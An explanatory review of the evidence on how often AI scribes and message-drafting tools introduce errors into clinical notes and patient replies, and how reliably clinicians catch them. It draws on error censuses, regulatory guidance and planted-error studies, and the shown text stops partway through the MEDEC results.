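# How well clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted clinical notes and patient messages

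## AI drafts in clinics and the clinician's duty to check them

Doctors, nurses and other clinicians spend much of their working day writing visit notes, answers to patients' questions and summaries for the next doctor. Since about 2023, hospitals and practices have used large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to draft some of this text. A clinician then checks and edits the draft and signs or sends it. After that, the text counts as the clinician's own. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) describes this as a shift from writing notes to editing them. The arrangement is safe only to the extent that clinicians find the mistakes in the drafts.

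### Three kinds of draft

Replying to patient messages is one common use of AI drafting. Nearly 90% of health systems in the United States have a patient portal, a website or app through which patients ask about symptoms, refills and test results. Message volume rose by 157% with the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, according to Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. A message arrives in the clinician's inbox inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds the patient's chart. The system sends the message to a language model, sometimes with material from the chart such as the assessment and plan from the last visit, and the model drafts a reply. The clinician can edit the draft or write a reply from scratch. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging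 through patient portals*, found that live pilots ran mainly in the inbox of Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, and often used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

A clinician reviewing an AI-drafted reply has the patient's message on the screen and the chart close by. They can easily see whether the draft answers the question, but they have to search the chart to check whether the advice suits the patient's kidney function or contradicts what a colleague told the patient last week.

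An ambient scribe works from speech. It records the consultation and drafts the note, in a process that O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, divide into five steps:

1. A microphone captures the conversation.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, with the speakers marked.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note, sometimes with the help of material from the chart.
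4. The clinician reviews and approves the draft.
5. The approved note goes into the record.

The same recording can also yield a referral or a letter to the patient. Errors can enter during transcription as well as summarising. O'Kane and colleagues cite a test on narrated orthodontic records in which one system changed the instructed time for wearing a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A note that matched that transcript would be wrong, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

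Many reviewers could not check the draft against the audio or transcript even if they wanted to. Products differ in how long they keep each. NHS England, which oversees the National Health Service in England, lists questions for buyers in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. They include whether the user can review the transcript at all and whether they can still do so once the note is ready. Without the transcript, the clinician has only their memory of the visit, and by the end of a clinic they may have seen a dozen other patients over several hours since then.

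To summarize a hospital stay, software collects admission notes, progress notes, test results and medication lists from the chart, and a model condenses them into a discharge summary or letter. A clinician edits and signs it, and it goes to the patient or to whoever takes over their care. The clinician can check the draft against the full written source, but a long stay leaves more text than anyone is likely to reread on the day of discharge, and the doctor who signs may not have been on the ward for the whole stay.

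### What counts as an error

An invented example helps with the terms. A 58-year-old woman sees her doctor about a knee that has hurt for a month. She takes ibuprofen for it, and 10 mg of lisinopril a day for her blood pressure. She mentions that her stools were black on two days last week, which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. The doctor tells her to stop the ibuprofen, orders a blood count and asks her to come back in a week. The scribe drafts this:

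> 58-year-old woman with one month of knee pain, treated with ibuprofen. Takes lisinopril 20 mg daily. No family history of stomach ulcers. Plan: stop ibuprofen, blood count, review in one week.

The missing black stools are an **omission**, something the draft should contain but does not, and the next doctor to read the note will not know what the blood count was for. The lisinopril dose is a **commission**, a wrong statement in the draft, whether invented or altered. The sentence about ulcers is a **hallucination**, a commission with no basis in the source, because nobody in the room talked about family history. (Some medical papers call this a confabulation.) The sentence might be true, but the reviewer cannot tell from the visit.

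Not all researchers classify these errors the same way. O'Kane and colleagues use only two categories, omissions and hallucinations, and define a hallucination as information not present in the source, so the altered dose would have to count as a hallucination. Error rates from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

These mistakes are **natural errors** if the scribe made them by itself, and **planted errors** if a researcher added them to a good draft on purpose. With planted errors, the researcher knows exactly what there is to find. If the doctor corrects the dose but misses the other two mistakes, the **detection rate**, the share of errors present that the reviewer finds and corrects, is one in three. The two missed mistakes are **residual errors**, which are still in the text after signing and go into the record under the doctor's name. If the doctor also changed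 a correct "one week" to "two weeks", that would be a **false alarm**.

Part of the explanation may be **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it. But a single miss is not enough to establish that, because the doctor may have checked carefully and forgotten about the stools.

Real cases show similar errors. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a warning about scribes that Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, issued in August 2026. One note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Another left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In a third case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning that the test had not found the nerve damage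 that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had the disease. Omitting one word had produced a false diagnosis, so errors of omission and commission can be hard to separate in practice. It was often patients who noticed the errors. These cases cannot show how common such errors are, but they do show that clinicians miss some of them.

### How widely clinicians use these drafts

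The best figures come from American hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a national survey run from April to October 2025. They weighted the answers from 2,203 nonfederal acute care hospitals to represent the whole country.

| Use of generative AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ambient documentation of visits | 73% |
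| Patient-portal messages | 42% |
| Discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Chart summaries for nursing handoff | 33% |
| Chart summaries for transition of care | 26% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in the previous year's survey. The 2025 figure was 77%. Part of the increase may come from the wording, since the earlier paper's title limits it to AI integrated with the EHR. The 2025 figure for integrated AI was 61%, still nearly double the previous year's.

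*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) supports this using Epic's data on its customers rather than hospitals' own answers. By June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic had installed, or were installing, an AI scribe from Epic's marketplace.

These figures are for hospitals, so they give little indication of how many clinicians use the tools or how often. The survey recorded each use as a yes or a no, so a hospital with one pilot clinic may count the same as one where every doctor has an AI scribe. For messages, the gap between having the tool and using it is large. In three of the early live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 12 to 20% of the drafts. Scribes are used heavily in some places. Raka and colleagues cite one integrated health system that used them to document more than 2.5 million encounters in one year.

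Figures for Britain are rougher. About 40% of general practitioners have said they used ambient scribes, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. Stanciuc counts 27 products in use in England's health service.

### Rules that rest on review

California has written the clinician's review into law. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to any health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice that uses generative AI to produce written or spoken patient communications about clinical information. Each communication must include a disclaimer about the AI and clear instructions for reaching a person. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services Bill (AB 3030)*.

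Section 1339.75(b) of the California Health and Safety Code exempts a communication from both duties if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" it. A clinic can therefore send a reply that a nurse has checked without disclosing that a model wrote it.

In August 2024 the Medical Board of California (2024) described a stricter version of the bill, in which a reviewed message would still have carried a disclaimer saying that AI had generated it and a human had reviewed it. Under the final law, a reviewed message needs no disclaimer. The exemption sets no minimum time for the review and no standard for what the reviewer should catch. Physicians who violate the law come under the state's medical boards, according to the digest printed with the California Legislature's *AB 3030*, but it is not obvious how a board would establish that someone had sent a message without reading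 it.

England relies on guidance. NHS England tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve a scribe's output before any further action. Its *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* states that the user is accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record. Users must check the notes every time, soon enough for a "meaningful review", and correct any inaccuracy before adding the text. Unlike California, NHS England considers it good practice to state in a letter that a scribe helped to write it, even after a professional has reviewed it.

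The same document allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deletion has good privacy reasons, but it also removes the material a second person could check the note against, so an organisation that wants to measure the errors remaining after sign-off has to plan for that before deletion.

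Clinician review also comes up in deciding which scribes count as medical devices and must meet device regulations. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) answered this question for Great Britain on 29 July 2026 in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). According to the MHRA, a scribe that only summarises a consultation is not a device, nor is a product that only drafts a discharge summary from the record. The legal test is the manufacturer's intended purpose, but in all five of the agency's examples of products that are not devices, the output goes to a clinician for review. One of its examples of a product that is a device is a scribe that saves transcripts to the record without review and orders follow-up tests by itself. Because that scribe also makes clinical decisions, the example does not settle whether a scribe that only skips the review is a device.

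NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders on the same day, said that users "remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" what the scribe produces. Its signatories, NHS England's chief digital, data and technology officer and the MHRA's chief executive, also told boards to consider automation bias among the risks.

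The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that this leaves responsibility with individual clinicians and hospital trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that critics say doctors have no training in judging the accuracy of such products. On 6 August 2026, England's health safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, announced its own investigation of the technology, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

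### Two conditions for review to work

Raka and colleagues argue that a clinician's review protects the record only if the reviewer has the skill to find the errors and actually checks the draft. They were writing about trainee doctors, but the point holds for anyone who signs a draft. In their view, the large deployment studies address neither condition, because they measure minutes saved and how burdened clinicians feel.

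Competence depends partly on training. Medical schools teach students to write notes from scratch, and writing makes them sort and weigh the facts in a way that reading a finished note does not. Raka and colleagues reviewed public material from the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding and found no curriculum that explicitly covered ambient scribes.

Whether reviewers can find an error also depends on what they can compare the draft with. Suppose the doctor of the woman with the sore knee is away, so a colleague signs the note after the software has deleted the transcript. The colleague can catch the error in the lisinopril dose because the chart lists the dose, but can't find out about the black stools, however carefully they check.

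It is hard to tell from outside whether a clinician read a draft, because a signature shows only that someone approved it. Review also takes time, which clinics adopt these tools to save. Raka and colleagues cite an evaluation of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centers, in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the EHR per eight hours of scheduled work. In simulations that O´Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one draft note. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but at that pace three additional edits a day would use up the time saved.

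The two conditions require different evidence. Researchers can test whether clinicians are able to find errors by planting some in drafts and asking clinicians to look for them, but these tests don't show whether the same clinicians check as carefully when they are signing their last note of the evening. Records from everyday use show whether clinicians changed the text, but not how many errors it contained.

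## Which errors AI drafts contain, and how often

Researchers need to know how many errors the drafts contained before review to calculate what share clinicians catch. Published estimates of the share of AI scribe notes with at least one error range from 6% to 97%. Products and models differ, but much of that range comes from who counts the errors and how they define one.

### Three commercial scribes on the same consultations

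*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) is a census of errors in notes from three unnamed commercial scribes. The authors ran the same 142 consultations through all three. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians seeing actors, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the authors wrote the other 40. One product wrote two notes per consultation, and the census covered 565 notes in all.

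Language models did most of the checking:

1. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, searched each note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model rated their importance, and the authors dropped the least important, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript for every possible error, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements.

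Only 618 findings, about one in ten, were verified. At least one verified failure appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The rate was 21% for one product and 40% and 42% for the other two. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the products, because the one with the lowest rate worked from a written transcript and the other two worked from audio.

These were the six largest groups of findings:

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
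|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | The note halved the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had specified |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The recording of a patient's name was inaudible, and the note called them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice without the diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
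| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | A note on a telephone call described examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The note recorded a heart tracing that the patient still had to book |

Several searches could turn up the same mistake, so the findings include repeats. The authors estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

Some medication errors were swaps between similar-sounding names, such as cetirizine, an antihistamine, for Cetraben, a skin cream. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A later doctor who believed that note could withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Stanciuc also reported errors in drug names and diagnoses in NHS cases, so these mistakes also happen outside simulated visits.

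The invented examinations are harder to explain as mishearing. On one telephone call about a rash, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had a physical examination section describing the rash. Anyone reading the note later would assume a clinician had seen the rash.

Some of the other errors may be less common in a real clinic. The scribes had no patient record, whereas a scribe connected to the EHR may already have the patient's name, sex and visit date. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The missing diagnoses all came from one product, which suggests a problem with its note format.

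Two clinicians checked separate samples of the findings the models kept. One, who was also an author, agreed with 20 of 21. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12. These checks suggest that most of the findings the models kept were correct, but they don't show how many errors the models rejected or never proposed.

The authors work at Composo and build evaluation tools, so they benefit commercially if hospitals question vendors' error rates. They did not use their own commercial products in the study, and they have released the prompts, the findings and the evidence from the transcripts so that others can repeat the count. The scribes' terms of service kept them from publishing the notes.

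### From 28% to 97% of the same notes

The central result of the census concerns how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes again under a different instruction. The model had previously been told to reject any error it could defensibly reject. Now it was told to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one. The notes, transcripts and model settings stayed the same.

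| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 to settle splits | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of notes flagged as containing an error from 28% to 97%. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. None of these figures is the true error rate, and a vendor, a hospital and a critic could each quote a different row of the table and still describe the same notes accurately.

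The instruction affected some kinds of error much more than others. A reviewer can check a dose or an invented fact against the transcript, but deciding whether a note should have mentioned that the patient lives alone takes judgement, and a reviewer looking for reasons to reject that kind of error can usually find one. Across the whole census, the models upheld 32% of the possible errors in doses and measured values but only 6% of the possible omissions. The contrast was clearest for text under the wrong heading. In the sample, the panel of models upheld 4% of those cases, while the reviewer with the looser instruction upheld 89%.

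The two clinicians who checked the findings also reviewed 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but then rejected. They didn't know which items had been rejected, and they judged all 13 genuine. This suggests that doctors' own standard is closer to the looser one. But between them they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. Nearly everything in the samples may have been a real error, or people asked to check a flag may tend to agree with it, and the study design can't distinguish between these explanations.

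According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's guidance requires organisations to obtain an AI scribe supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but there is no standard for calculating it. A buyer would do better to ask how the supplier counted errors, and to see some that its reviewers decided not to count.

### What doctors report about their own notes

The census used staged consultations. One of the larger counts from real patients comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians who had volunteered to try a scribe to rate a sample of their own draft notes. The physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes the scribe drafted.

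| Problem in the draft | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Something from the visit that was wrong or attributed to the wrong person | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the notes got a perfect score. The physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 for how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They gave an error a 4 or 5 in 19 notes (5.3%). One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly said that a patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. If the sample was typical, the scribe produced about 400 drafts in two months with an error that serious.

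These are only the errors that the physicians noticed. They usually rated a note on the day of the visit, a median of 3.9 hours later, and compared it with what they remembered and would have written themselves. A symptom that the patient mentioned and the doctor forgot would not appear in the count. The physicians were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. The pilot therefore gives a fair idea of which errors doctors recognise when asked to look, but its count is probably too low.

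About a third of the notes had some problem in both the pilot and the census. This match could easily be a coincidence rather than confirmation, given how much the census figure changed with a new instruction. The shares of notes with omissions were also close, at 18% in the pilot and 15.4% in the census.

### How many of the errors are omissions

Omissions are usually the most common type of error in simulated audits. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's part and researchers read the patient's, while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note. The residents then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 83% of the errors from one product and 54% of those from the other.

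In other audits, omissions made up a share of errors within or just above that range. Anderson and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, tested five scribes on 14 simulated visits and found that 76% of errors were omissions. Kernberg and colleagues gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe, and 86% of its errors were omissions.

In the census, omissions were 23% of the verified findings and commissions were 63%. The low share of omissions may not mean that the scribes' notes were more complete, because the models looked extensively for omissions and then rejected most of those they found. If they had upheld omissions at the same rate as invented facts, omissions would have been the largest group. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks for an allergy in the allergy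 section and doesn't find it there might still count it as an omission.

Software may also undercount omissions for a more general reason. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the census, reports that an **LLM judge**, a second language model that reads the source and the draft and flags errors, is much worse at catching missing facts than wrong ones. But the counting method cannot explain all of the variation, because the two products that Biro and colleagues tested differed by 29 percentage points under the same reviewers.

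### Why 1.47% can be a lot

Error rates look far lower when counted by sentence. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors compare 450 notes written by GPT-4 with their transcripts, sentence by sentence. Two doctors read each pair, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The transcripts came from the same collection of British consultations that the census later used. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences and judged that the notes omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences.

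These percentages have different denominators. A note had about 29 sentences on average and a transcript about 110, so the totals are easier to compare per note:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 | 1,712 of 49,590 |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Share rated major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors in all 450 notes | 84 | 286 |

If the 191 hallucinated sentences were spread randomly across the notes, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one, even though a vendor could describe the same notes as 98.5% free of hallucinations.

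An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A reviewer who looks only for invented statements would therefore miss most of the major errors.

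The averages also combine prompts with very different error rates. The 450 notes came from 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, which produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 under an ordinary structured prompt. Revising the structured prompt cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was refining the prompts for its own product, so they had an interest in showing that errors could be reduced. The results still show that an error rate applies to a particular model and prompt, so a clinic can't assume that last year's figure holds after the vendor changes either one.

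### People make errors too

An error rate for AI drafts is more informative alongside the rate for human writing, but the census included no human-written notes. The best comparison is of discharge summaries. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares a physician's summary with a model's for each of 100 hospital stays. Twenty-two senior physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed the summaries in July 2024 without knowing which was which.

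| Average | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of each error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |

The model made 60% more errors than the physicians, and its errors were about as harmful on average. The reviewers found its summaries more concise but less complete, and had no clear preference overall. A reader's general impression of a summary is therefore a poor guide to how many errors it contains.

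As a rough estimate, a clinician would have to correct 37% of the errors in an average draft (1.09 of 2.91), and add none, to bring it down to the physicians' level. That is a low standard, and it would still leave nearly two errors in each summary.

A later study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found a smaller difference in accuracy. At a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. They scored the model's summaries about the same as the physicians' for correctness but lower for completeness. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

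AI scribes wrote worse notes than people did in a test by the US Veterans Health Administration. The researchers recorded five staged primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 people write notes from the recordings. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 30 raters, who did not know the source of the notes, scored the human notes higher in all five cases. The widest gap was for a visit about back pain with background noise, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. When the patient and clinician wore masks, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8. Across the five cases, the AI scribes lost the most points on thoroughness, HealthDay reports.

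The people in that test had an advantage over most doctors, because they wrote from a recording and had no patient to look after at the same time. A small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared scribe notes with notes that clinicians wrote in ordinary practice. The scribe notes scored slightly higher overall, 37.06 to 34.6 out of 40. They were more thorough than the clinicians' notes but slightly less accurate. The trial covers only 18 pairs of notes, so it can't outweigh the larger test, but it is a reminder that busy clinicians' notes leave things out too.

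Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which raters marked hallucinations in 31% of the vendor's AI scribe notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. Physicians may sometimes record things that nobody said. The raters may also have counted ordinary clinical shorthand as hallucinations, in which case the 31% is too high as well.

### Clinicians and software on the same notes

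One comparison comes close to measuring how much clinicians miss. In an August 2026 preprint, Bergman and colleagues compared scribe notes with clinicians' notes for 385 paired consultations in five countries. All the researchers were affiliated with the scribe's vendor. Fox and colleagues report that, in this study, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the scribe's notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%.

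The clinicians appear to have missed errors. If the software was right every time and flagged every note that the clinicians flagged, the clinicians caught only about a quarter of the faulty notes. The census gives this some support, since even a model told to reject whatever it could found errors in 28% of notes. But the census covered different consultations, and its scribes had no patient records.

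The other reading is that the software flags too much. If the clinicians were right, three-quarters of the notes it flagged were false alarms. The woman with the sore knee, for example, takes lisinopril for her blood pressure. If the scribe lists "hypertension" among her conditions, a strict reviewer would flag it as a diagnosis that nobody stated, but most doctors would leave it alone. Differences in judgment like this can produce a gap of the same size even if the clinicians miss no errors. Fox and colleagues cite work by another vendor's research team, Vachhani and colleagues, in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inferences no longer counted as errors.

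Asking more clinicians to decide whether a flagged error is genuine may not help much. In a separate preprint, Bergman and colleagues had ten clinicians make this judgment. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians' agreement was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Both explanations are probably partly true, and the two percentages alone can't show how much each contributes. It would help to know which kinds of error made up the difference. Missed wrong doses would be hard to explain as a difference of opinion, but debatable inferences would be weak evidence that the clinicians weren't vigilant. A firmer answer requires drafts whose errors the researchers already know.

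## Tests that plant errors in drafts

In ordinary use, a clinic can count the errors its doctors correct but not the ones they miss. A doctor who fixes three mistakes in a week's notes has caught all of them if the drafts contained three, but only a tenth if they contained thirty. Researchers who plant errors in drafts know how many they planted, so they can calculate a detection rate.

Planting errors also saves researchers from having to search many drafts for them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six omissions and only one hallucination, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false statement. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one error. At one hallucination per 50 drafts,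 researchers would have to audit about 1,000 drafts to find 20 hallucinations.

### How to plant an error

Planting an error, such as changing a dose from 10 mg to 20 mg, is easier than making sure the rest of the draft is correct. If the draft contains other mistakes, researchers may count it as a false alarm when a reviewer flags one.

Clinician-written notes may already contain errors, which makes them unsafe to use unchanged in these tests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the team that conducted the census of three scribes, used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Strict audits produce high counts, as the census showed, but even a fraction of these discrepancies would spoil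 a test built around one planted error. The team therefore listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the notes to match before planting a single error in each copy.

Omissions are the hardest errors to plant because notes often repeat facts. About a third of the facts the team looked for in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place. The team tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and 55 of those attempts failed a check by other models, mostly because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. For example, the note about the woman with the sore knee mentions ibuprofen in both the history and the plan. Deleting only the first mention leaves an instruction to stop a drug that the patient was apparently never taking. A reviewer could spot that gap from the odd instruction alone, without remembering the visit.

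Researchers can also check model-written drafts for mistakes and use the faulty ones in the test. They still know which errors clinicians should catch, and the errors are realistic, but they are limited to the kinds of error the model happens to make.

### Twenty physicians and 18 patient messages

The most direct test of clinicians comes from Biro, Handley and colleagues, who also audited two commercial scribes. Their paper, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers worked at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area.

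Each physician went through 18 simulated patient messages. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the 18 drafts contained a significant error:

| Error in the draft | Category | What a reviewer needed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | Objective inaccuracy | Close reading |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Objective inaccuracy | Knowledge of current guidance |
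| No mention that the symptoms could mean a blood clot and were urgent | Potentially harmful omission | Recognising the signs in the patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis taken for a stomach bug | Potentially harmful omission | Recognising the signs in the message about the child |

In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood, which can kill a child who isn't treated quickly. Medical Economics reports that the message described textbook signs of the condition, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. The researchers classed this as an omission because the draft lacked the urgent warning, although a stomach virus was also the wrong explanation.

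The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* counted an error as caught only if the physician's edits removed it before the message went out. A physician who made the tone warmer but left the vaccination advice unchanged counted as missing the error, as did one who noticed the misspelt drug but left it because they assumed the patient would understand. The score therefore shows which errors would have reached patients, which may be slightly more than the physicians failed to notice.

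epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it sufficiently. Medical Economics likewise reports that at least 65% missed each one. The detection rate was therefore 25% to 35%.

Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least four others (13 misses minus nine unedited drafts) and at most eight (15 minus seven) edited the draft but still missed the error.

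| What the physician did with a faulty draft | Physicians out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fixed the error | 5 to 7 |
| Edited the draft but left the error in | 4 to 8 |
| Sent the draft unedited | 7 to 9 |

In the case of the child with ketoacidosis, five physicians fixed the error in the draft reply and 15 did not. Six to eight of those 15 edited other parts of the draft, so treating any edit as a sign of careful review would have misclassified them.

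On average, each physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project. That is about 53 misses in 80 decisions. (The figure doesn't quite fit 80 complete answers, since 53 misses would be 66.3% and 54 would be 67.5%, but the difference is too small to matter.)

Only one physician fixed all four errors, but that mostly reflects the number of errors each person faced. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would still miss at least one of the four about 59% of the time. The detection rate is a better summary because it doesn't depend on how many errors the researchers planted.

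The number of physicians who caught each error differed by at most two. This is surprising because a misspelling should be easier to catch than a rare emergency. Some physicians may have barely read the drafts and would have missed any error in them. With only four errors and 20 physicians, the similarity could also be due to chance.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* interprets the result as a sign that human reviewers, unlike the software it tested, catch omissions about as often as objective errors. The evidence is thin, with only two errors of each kind. These omissions were also easier to check than most in a scribe's note, because the physician had the patient's own account of the symptoms on the screen. A doctor whose scribe has left out a patient's black stools has to remember that the patient mentioned them.

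### What the physicians thought of the drafts

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced mental workload. Three-quarters called them empathetic, the same share called them safe to use, and 70% called them accurate.

Some of this is reasonable, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of the four errors and a doctor can find a set of drafts helpful even if a few need rewriting. The answers about safety are harder to defend. Fifteen of the 20 physicians said the drafts were safe, but only one person in the study had fixed every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a faulty reply. A clinic that asks its doctors whether AI drafts are safe will learn how they feel about the drafts, which in this study had little to do with how many errors they caught.

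Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. They also mention automation bias and burnout. These explanations are plausible, but the detection rates would look the same whichever was right.

### Two doctors who knew they were looking for errors

The results look much better when doctors' only task is to find errors. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of 3,848 clinical texts for testing error detection. Each text is either correct or contains one wrong statement about the diagnosis, the next step in management, the treatment, the drug or the organism behind an infection. None of the errors is an omission, and the texts are not AI drafts.

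Most of the texts come from medical exam questions, with a right or wrong answer written into the case description. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Medical students planted errors in half of these notes. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a reader could find it without opening the patient's chart.

Two doctors worked through 569 texts from the test set. For each one, they had to say whether it contained an error and, if so, identify the sentence and write a correction.

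| Share of texts the doctor got right | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was an error, all texts | 80% | 72% |
| Whether there was an error, exam-based texts | 81% | 69% |
| Whether there was an error, hospital notes | 76% | 77% |
| Which sentence was wrong, if any, all texts | 66% | 67% |
| Which sentence was wrong, if any, hospital notes | 42% | 71% |

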